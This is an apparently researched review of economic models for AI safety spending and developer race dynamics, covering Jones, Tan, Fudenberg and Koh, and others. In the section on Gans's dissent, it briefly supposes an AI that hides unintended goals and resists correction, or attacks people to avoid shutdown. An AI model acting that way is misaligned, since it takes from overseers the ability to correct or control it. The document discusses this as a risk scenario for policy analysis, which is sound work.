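| Present people only, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Present people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Optimal spending is between zero and 1% of income in fewer than 2% of the runs in the first row, so a society in this model should almost always spend either a lot or nothing. The percentages are shares of runs across the ranges that Jones chose, and they don't measure how likely it is that zero is the right answer in the real world.

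### When the best level is zero

Zero is best when the first dollar of safety spending buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × (willingness to pay) < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would remove and T is the number of years before the danger comes. Willingness to pay means the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case it is 0.6, because half a percentage point of risk is at stake and a life is worth about 120 years' consumption. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so people should spend.

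If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left-hand side would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would be zero. It would also be zero if either the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, since the left-hand side would then be 0.6.

### What happens when income doubles

We can solve Jones's equation for a richer society, though his paper doesn't vary income. Suppose income doubles now and in the future, and a dollar buys as much safety as before. With γ = 2, the value of a life in dollars rises about 4.4-fold. Safety spending rises 2.3-fold, and its share of income goes from 15.8% to about 18%. The share rises so little because the society has already bought the cheaper reductions in risk.

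Estimates of how the value of life rises with income suggest that γ is 0.58 instead. At that value, the share starts at about 19% and falls to about 14% when income doubles. The richer society still spends more on safety, but less than twice as much.

Safety might also become more expensive as income grows, since much of the money would pay skilled people's salaries. If halving the removable risk always takes a full year's output, even as output grows, the share rises to about 24% with γ = 2. The same fraction of income then buys no more protection than before, while survival is worth more relative to consumption.

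### Ten years of costs

These results share a problem that Jones does not discuss. The arithmetic below is a check on his paper, not a finding from it.

Paying 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth about 120 years' consumption, this reduction is worth about 0.4 years' consumption, a quarter of what it costs. Even eliminating the half of the risk that spending can remove would be worth only 0.6 years' income, by Jones's own figure, so spending 1.6 years' income can't be worthwhile.

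The discrepancy comes from the units. Jones sets first-period income to 1. In a footnote on the effectiveness of spending, he treats a year's output as one tenth of that, so 1 must mean ten years' income. But he values a life at 180 in the same units, a figure he got by dividing $10 million by one year's consumption. In units of ten years, it would be 18. The model therefore overstates the value of survival tenfold relative to what people give up for it.

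Correcting this divides the right-hand side of the equation by ten, so its value at zero spending falls from 4.23 to 0.42. The first dollar of safety spending then buys only 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best level of spending is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the removable risk is above about 1.2 percentage points. If money can remove half of the risk, as in the main case, the total risk has to be above about 2.4%. Discounting the later payments at 1% a year hardly changes these figures.

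In the equation, making a life ten times less valuable has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones's answers are therefore correct for risks ten times as large as the ones he attaches to them:

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share by Jones's equation | Best share with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
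| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Of the other variations in Jones's paper, only the one with a future generation still justifies any spending, and its optimum falls from 29.5% to about 5%. In the simulations with risks of up to 2%, a rough calculation gives an optimum of zero in about five runs out of six, instead of one in three. With risks of up to 10%, the optimum is zero in about half the runs. A society with twice today's income would spend about 4% of that income at a 1% risk, if γ is 2 and safety costs no more than it does now.

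Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, reads the main result differently, as 16% of $86,000, or about $14,000 per person. If people pay this only once, the value Jones puts on a life is in the right units, but spending has to be far more effective than Jones says. A year's output would have to remove all but a thousandth of the removable risk instead of half of it. If people spread this payment evenly over the ten years, the best level of spending is about 2% of income a year.

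Later versions don't resolve the matter. Jones's August 2025 slides keep the same units and report the same simulations. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most cases. In the January 2026 interview with Gilson, he again gave a mean of just over 8%, with zero in about a third of the simulations.

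Jones's simplest argument still holds. Removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of output a year for twenty years, but that is the most people should pay to remove the entire risk. The error affects only the model's estimate of how much to spend on removing part of it.

The case for large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones's 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the danger were that large and came within ten years, optimal spending in the corrected model would be 8% to 16% of output. Lashkari quotes critics who say the survey is framed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. He also suggests that a planner who doesn't know the risk could follow a more cautious rule and choose the spending that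 works best under the worst plausible probability. Someone who thought the risk was between 0.1% and 5% would plan for 5%.

### What the first dollars buy

A result of zero spending also depends on the shape of Jones's risk function, in which the first billion dollars is only slightly more effective than the next. Real safety work may have cheap early gains that soon run out. If the elasticity were 0.01 at every level of spending, the first dollars would be extremely productive and spending nothing would never be best. Jones's round numbers, corrected for ten years of costs, would then give spending of 0.18% of output, or about $50 billion a year for the United States.

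In the August slides, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of output, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years, this would cost each of 340 million Americans about $2,900. With a life ten years from now worth $6.8 million after discounting, the programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or one twenty-fifth of a 1% risk. At the effectiveness Jones assumes, it would lower the chance by only 0.012 points.

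Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Jones ended his July 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is that such spending works. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) worried that a government that suddenly spent $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, since many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse. Jones's risk function rules this out by assuming that more spending always lowers the risk.

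Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how developers build AI. If the safest option is to slow down, the benefits of AI arrive later. Jones's budget leaves out this loss because his planner gets all of AI's growth whatever the value of x.

### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones first compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People limited their activities to protect themselves, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its output. He suggests that if this loss was reasonable for a 0.3% risk, similar spending to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile, since many experts think that risk is at least as large.

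However, the pandemic loss was roughly 4% of one year's output, not 4% a year for a decade. Scaled up proportionally to a 1% risk, the loss would be about 13% of a year's output, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think the response was optimal. He also cites his earlier paper with Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's output to avoid the pandemic altogether. Like the $100,000 for AI, this is the value of removing the whole danger, and it doesn't show what a partial reduction is worth.

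In *Existential AI risk*, economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's general conclusion that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but she questions both of his benchmarks. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone else too, so it has less reason to pay.

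Chevalier prefers to look at asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and which one country can deflect for the benefit of all. She estimates that American planetary defence, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path, cost at most $3 billion, and guesses that it halved the risk from asteroids. If so, it lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, equivalent to saving about 4,000 of the country's 340 million people. That is about $750,000 a life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. With her figure, his model gives zero as the best level of spending, even without any correction for time.

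Low spending on asteroids may mean that people value preventing extinction less than preventing the same number of separate deaths, or that the government fails to provide what people want. Chevalier reports a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said that NASA should not do it at all. She also suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge. If so, the asteroid budget is poor evidence of what survival is worth, though it is good evidence of what governments will pay. Her estimate also divides the whole cost by a rough guess at how much the programme achieved, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

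### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Longtermists are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, and many of them want to prevent extinction mainly because it would keep enormous numbers of future people from ever living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley say they think this argument shouldn't guide a democracy, because governments that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which most voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

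The calibration starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years, which put the existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together, these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% over the next ten years. The world will have at most 9 billion people, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths of that, or about 1%. For an American, this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

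As calculated earlier, removing a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans. A programme that cost $100 billion in total, rather than per year, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Comparing total cost with total risk reduction avoids the problem with Jones's units. It also matches how American agencies already judge safety rules, which Shulman and Thornley think makes it politically realistic. In their view, longtermists should only have to persuade voters to pay for things like refuges, which would help civilisation recover but do little for people alive today.

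But a high risk does not by itself justify a large budget. In Jones's main case the danger is also about 1%, yet spending on it fails a cost-benefit test when every year's cost is counted, because it removes too little of the danger. Shulman and Thornley therefore need programmes that are cheap and effective. These are easier to find for pandemics, where they recommend better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. For AI, they recommend cautious deployment and more research on aligning systems with human intentions, but it is much harder to estimate how much a given sum would lower the risk. Their best defence is that a cheap programme doesn't need to remove much of the risk to be worthwhile. This argument supports many modest programmes better than it supports a budget of several percent of national output.

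Another commenter in the forum thread compared Jones's $10 million per life with charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. This is a serious objection to paying close to $10 million if the goal is to save as many lives as possible. It is less serious for Shulman and Thornley because they ask what a government should buy for its own citizens, and the same comparison would count against most American road safety spending.

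### Gans's dissent

Economist Joshua Gans, who is not the Gan of the race model described earlier, heard Jones's argument at a conference on the economics of transformative AI. He doubts that superintelligent AI would be likely to kill everyone. He thinks the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI development dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is too valuable to them. In the argument he wants to refute, a superintelligence would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. Gans replies that people have good reason to leave AI running as long as it remains useful to them, so it has no need to get rid of them.

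This makes one kind of catastrophe less likely, in which an AI attacks people to stop them from switching it off for good. But developers often modify or replace very valuable systems because they want better ones. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. If the developers discovered this, they would want to change its goals, however much money it was making. The system could achieve many such goals better by hiding them and resisting correction.

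Gans's premise about slowing down is also open to question, because developers could keep going even if AI's dangers outweighed its benefits for society as a whole. In his interview with Gilson, Jones describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two developers who both race although both would prefer to be careful. He adds that each laboratory may think it is safer than the others.

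The argument also would not apply to people who use AI to do harm, for instance by designing a lethal virus. Jones lists this as a separate kind of existential risk, and Gans agrees that it deserves more attention. Gans's dissent could still change how much a planner should spend. If half of a 4% risk came from AI takeover and he were right to dismiss that half, the remaining 2% would be too low to justify any spending in the corrected model. At the full 4%, the planner would spend about 6% of income each year.

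## Why competing developers spend less than a planner would

AI developers have reason to spend less on safety than a planner would, because most of the losses in a catastrophe would fall on other people and because a careful developer may lose the race to a careless one. In the example below, a planner would spend $112 billion on safety and a single developer would spend nothing. A race can also push a developer to release a system it expects to lose money on. In one model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to that decision, but only if the developer is certain that a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous system.

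### Spending without a race

As an illustration, suppose safety spending can reduce a 1% risk of catastrophe, with every $10 billion halving the risk that remains. Three developers are worth $1 trillion each and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. The planner counts the lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion in total.

The first $10 billion of safety spending lowers the risk by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth only $5 billion to a single developer, so the developer does not spend the money. It is worth $15 billion to the three developers together and $17 trillion to the planner.

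More generally, let M be the removable risk, K the loss in a catastrophe and X the total spent on safety. The risk that remains is M × e^(−aX), where a measures how effective the money is. (Jones uses the same curve for the removable part of his risk.) The next dollar lowers the expected loss by aMK × e^(−aX) dollars. Whoever would lose K should keep spending until this falls to one dollar, which gives

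X = ln(aMK)/a,

or zero if aMK is below 1. In the example, a is 0.0693 per billion dollars.

| Who decides | Loss in a catastrophe | aMK | Best total spending | Removable risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $1 trillion | 0.69 | Nothing | 1% |
| Coordinated industry | $3 trillion | 2.1 | $10.6 billion | 0.48% |
| Planner | $3,400 trillion | 2,357 | $112 billion | 0.0004% |

A developer would start to spend on safety once it was worth more than $1.44 trillion. Three developers worth $2 trillion each would spend $4.7 billion in total, exactly what one of them would spend alone, because each developer's spending also protects the others. Once their combined spending reaches that amount, none of them gains by adding more. If they coordinated, they would spend $20.6 billion.

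When both the planner and the developers spend something, the shortfall is

ln(planner's loss/developers' loss)/a.

Each doubling of the ratio adds $10 billion to the shortfall. The planner's loss is about 1,130 times the coordinated industry's, or just over ten doublings, so the shortfall is about $101 billion. It does not depend on the removable risk M. If M were 10% instead of 1%, the planner and the coordinated industry would each spend $33 billion more. A lone developer would then spend $28 billion, because a large enough risk makes safety spending worthwhile even for a company that counts only its own losses.

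Greater wealth narrows the spending gap between the planner and the coordinated industry only if what developers stand to lose grows faster than the social loss. If incomes and the value of AI companies both double, then with γ = 2 the value of a life rises about 4.4-fold and the gap widens by about $11.5 billion. If the value of a life instead rises more slowly than income, with an elasticity of 0.8, the gap narrows by $2 billion. AI companies could grow much faster than the economy, but even a tenfold rise in their value would close only a third of the gap if the value of a life stayed the same.

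A shortfall also exists only if some safety spending is worthwhile. If halving the removable risk cost a full year of American output, about $29 trillion, as Jones assumes, the planner in this example would spend nothing either, so there would be no shortfall.

### Racing to the precipice

Safety costs developers money, and in a race it can also make them lose the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later papers cite it.

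In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on capability and the less it depends on reducing safety.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

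Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The added danger matters to the team's decision only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en),

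and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes less care.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
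|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks, which pushes stronger teams to cut safety too. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2, that is 20% at full enmity and 40% at half.

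Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution. The winner is then more likely to be highly capable and therefore careful. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The paper doesn't include a planner, but a planner would choose full safety, as would a coordinated group of teams, because some team wins whatever happens and no team is worse off when the winner is safer. Racing therefore causes all the danger in the table. The model shows clearly how competition reduces safety, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because in reality more safety work could delay AI or make it less useful, and a planner would accept some risk to avoid that.

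### Splitting an industry among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts towards speed, so AGI arrives earlier and doom is more likely once it arrives. An example that is not from the paper shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals gains no advantage by going 10% faster, because it wins anyway. With one equal rival, going 10% faster raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. With nine equal rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. The same increase in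 speed therefore raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals.

The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but in a larger market they expect AGI to do them more harm than good and race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

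Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers doom risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it above that size. In markets with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase doom risk in a small industry even if it would reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

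Safety delays AGI in this model, so a planner would not simply choose the safest outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each raise welfare, but only in some circumstances. A binding commitment works because rivals have a reason to slow down when a firm convincingly promises to go slower. Companies may also ask for regulation out of self-interest. The economists told UChicago Harris that a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

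### The price of computing power

The cost of computing power also affects how much safety competing developers choose. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety, it gets

performance p = B × X_p^β, and

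safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

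Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every developer bears a loss if there is one. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to look for the equilibrium, letting each developer respond to the others' choices until none wants to change its own. They test their conclusions on many sets of parameter values but do not prove them.

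For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1, and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1. Lower prices then lead it to use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. Its odds fall to 4.5 to 1 if θ is 2, but rise to almost 13 to 1 if θ is 0.5. Cheaper chips therefore make AI more dangerous if safety doesn't keep up with performance as developers use more of them. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have far less evidence about how safety responds to computing power than about how performance does.

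A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to worry about winning and can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy may do harm, because it increases performance without ending the competition. The result also requires a fixed prize, because a developer that valued a better or earlier AI for its own sake would keep pushing for performance after its rivals had dropped out.

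It is harder to say which developer should get a moderate subsidy. In some simulations, one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. Subsidising the more productive developer works best when the safety tax is moderately high, because this widens its lead and eases the competitive pressure on it, but when the tax is very high it is best to subsidise nobody.

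Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and this can outweigh the cautious developer's extra care. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the cautious developer is reliably better only when its rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how much they expect a disaster to harm them, helping the less cautious one is often safer.

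The person setting prices in this model wants only to prevent disaster, whereas a planner would also weigh the benefits of AI and the cost of subsidies. The model can therefore show which subsidies reduce danger, but not how much safety society should want. A coordinated industry with a positive θ would buy almost no performance, because one of its firms would win the same prize anyway. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, all spending on performance is waste for the industry as a whole.

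### Deploying at an expected loss

In these models, a developer that fears disaster more has some reason to be safer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which that reason disappears. Two rivals, mainly imagined as the United States and China, decide whether to deploy AGI. The system is worth V and works safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

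deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I, and

coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not a developer deploys first, so deploying first is better for the developer whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

A developer that simply wanted to avoid an expected loss would require πV to exceed I + (1 − π)D. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would require it to exceed I + 2(1 − π)D. Suppose that deployment costs $0.1 trillion and the system is 90% likely to be safe:

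| Smallest prize that justifies deployment | D is $10 trillion | D is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| To beat the rival | $0.11 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| To avoid an expected loss | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| For Tan's planner | $2.3 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the suicide region. With D at $10 trillion and a prize of $1 trillion, a developer expects to lose $0.2 trillion by deploying. But it expects to lose $1 trillion if its rival deploys instead, so it goes first. A larger catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which both rivals race at an expected loss, rather than deterring them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find similar behaviour above their critical market size.

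The planner in this model counts only the two competitors. If they were companies, this planner would represent a coordinated industry, and one who also counted the public would hold back much longer. If the planner also counted the American lives from the opening example, the smallest acceptable prize would rise to about $380 trillion, unless AI brought the public large benefits beyond the prize.

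Tan argues that even a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race. Suppose such an accident convinced both rivals that their systems were only 70% safe. The prize needed to make racing worthwhile would rise only from $0.11 trillion to $0.14 trillion, because the rivals would still ignore the shared loss. But this assumes that nothing else changes. An accident might also lead governments to impose liability or convince each rival that the other would stop, and either would change the race.

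### When the size of the catastrophe matters again

The catastrophe cancels out only if a developer expects the same loss whether it deploys or holds back. This requires more than a catastrophe that would harm everyone equally. The rival must be certain to deploy, and its system must be exactly as dangerous. With the same figures as before, small departures from these conditions change the decision a great deal:

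| What the developer expects | Smallest prize if D is $10 trillion | If D is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival certain to deploy, equally safe | $0.11 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| 10% chance that the rival never deploys | $0.22 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 50% chance that the rival never deploys | $0.67 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| Rival certain to deploy, 91% safe | $0.22 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
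| Rival certain to deploy, 89% safe | Any prize | Any prize |

The last row is what Tan calls the saviour's trap. A developer that thinks its rival is slightly less safe has an extra reason to deploy first, which gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. The developers most worried about catastrophe may therefore race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe the other is more dangerous, though they can't both be right.

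The paper gives less attention to the opposite case. If holding back gave the rival time for more safety research, the rival's system might be 91% safe when deployed. The developer would then have a reason to wait, and that reason would be stronger the worse a catastrophe would be.

Legal liability also prevents the cancellation, because it falls only on the developer that deploys. In Tan's formula, that developer pays an extra penalty if its system causes a catastrophe. A penalty of D eliminates the suicide region, and a penalty of 2D makes the developer as cautious as Tan's planner. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no one could post 2D, which is $20 trillion in the example. But the formula's penalty applies only if a catastrophe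 occurs, which has a 10% chance in the example, while a developer that deploys without a certificate would forfeit the money either way. A certain forfeit of $2 trillion would therefore have the same effect, though that is still an enormous sum.

Tan discusses a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI, which would give developers less reason to hurry. Modest sharing would have little effect. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the smallest prize worth racing for would only double, to $0.22 trillion. To make the rivals as cautious as Tan's planner, the loser would have to receive about 48%, leaving the winner almost no advantage.

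The assumption that the rival is certain to deploy matters most. With a prize of $1 trillion, a developer that was sure its rival would never deploy would hold back too, since deploying would bring an expected loss of $0.2 trillion and waiting would bring no loss. If each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to deploy. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which such restraint is stable when the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they consider rivals before a race begins, while he considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

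That is a fair description of the difference, but it means the suicide region depends on pessimism about the rival as well as on the shared catastrophe. Tan's analysis of monitoring supports this. If a developer can verify that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it can ignore the race and weigh the full danger. But once the rival gets close, the same information may cause a last-minute sprint.

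The effect of monitoring depends on what it reveals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know each other's strength are never safer than teams that know nothing. But Jensen and colleagues describe a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022) in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race that a developer can almost certainly win by cutting corners.

Tan's calculation compares the payoffs of going first and second at a single moment, so it can't show how trust or suspicion would develop over a long race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at every date, which lets one pause and see whether the other does the same.

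## Models in which rivalry or prices restrain developers

Competing developers sometimes have selfish reasons to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can keep to a safe pace if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they gain from racing, and if each expects the other to respond to its actions. But the danger has to be large. In their model, firms will accept one percentage point of yearly hazard for each extra point of profit growth, whereas Jones's planner would want about six points of consumption growth for the same hazard. Market prices can also discourage unsafe behaviour, but shared risk weakens this effect in one model, and another model covers only ordinary business accidents.

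### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, the hazard depends on the size of the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

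Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. (These are not the α and β of earlier models.) Because α is larger than β, both firms get richer if they advance together. Safety research advances at speed g whatever the firms do, and neither firm pays for it, so a shortfall in safety here means that the firms are advancing too fast.

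Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they stay on the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race at full speed, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard λ is added to the discount rate. Racing is therefore worth

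1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The firms trade hazard for growth one for one because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Jones's planner also counts the lives lost, so it requires more growth for the same increase in hazard.

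### When racing is a trap

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 50% a year, that its rival's progress lowers it by 30%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Racing then adds 10 points to yearly profit growth. Let the firms discount profits at 25% a year. (At 20% or less, racing without any danger would be worth an infinite amount.)

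| Yearly hazard while racing | Each firm's value if both race | Each firm's value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years' profit | 6.7 years' profit | Only racing |
| 15% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

At an annual hazard of 5%, both firms want to race and neither would sign an agreement to go slower, although ten years of racing would bring a 39% chance of disaster. Jones's planner would accept a hazard of at most about 1.7% for the same extra growth. For hazards between 1.7% and 10%, the firms therefore go too fast because they ignore everyone else's losses, and they would do so even if they trusted each other completely.

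At 15%, each firm would be worth a third more if both paced. Pacing and racing are both equilibria. The hazard depends on the faster firm, so a firm that is level with a racing rival would lose profit by slowing down without lowering the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the trap with a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. Racing is worth 0.345 to the firm in their units. Pacing until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by their formulas, 0.370 if the rival paces too. The firm therefore gains from slowing down only if its rival then does the same.

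Racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 25% in the example. A leading firm can remove the danger for a while by pacing, but growth from its own progress then slows. Above this cutoff, it would pace even against a rival that never slowed down.

The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it widens with the harm that rivals do to each other. If a rival's progress lowered profit by 40% a year instead of 30%, pacing would be better for both firms at hazards above 5%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 25%. Stronger competition therefore increases what firms could gain if both paced, without making it any more certain that they will.

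Pacing is also not always the most profitable arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh describe another equilibrium, in which firms take turns to develop at some risk of disaster. With the figures above and a hazard of 15%, some such arrangement would earn both firms more than pacing, so even firms that cooperate perfectly can choose to accept some risk.

### Why danger deters here and cancels in the suicide region

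In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect a developer's decision because the rival will deploy its system anyway. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model when two firms are tied and one is certain to keep racing. The other firm faces the same hazard at any speed, so it races however large the hazard is.

Danger deters firms from racing when their choices can change it. A firm that is ahead determines the hazard by itself. When the firms are level, each can still influence the other, because each observes the other's progress and can change speed at any time. If both are pacing and one starts to race, the hazard rises for both and the rival may race too. The firm that raced first then loses the safe growth it would have had.

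The two models also differ in what a leader wins. Tan's race is winner-takes-all, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout, and a firm that pauses keeps its current profit and can start again. Their model seems closer to today's AI industry, in which several companies sell similar products. Tan's could become the better description if a lead of a few months let one developer shut out the rest.

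### Safety progress, patience and secrecy

Faster safety progress makes racing less attractive, because firms that pace have to give up less growth. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed in the example, both firms would be better off pacing once the hazard reached 2%, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 5%. However, if the hazard rises from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and does so slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

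Patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises with distance, because they give more weight to the larger dangers later in a race. If the hazard is constant, patience has no effect on the cutoffs.

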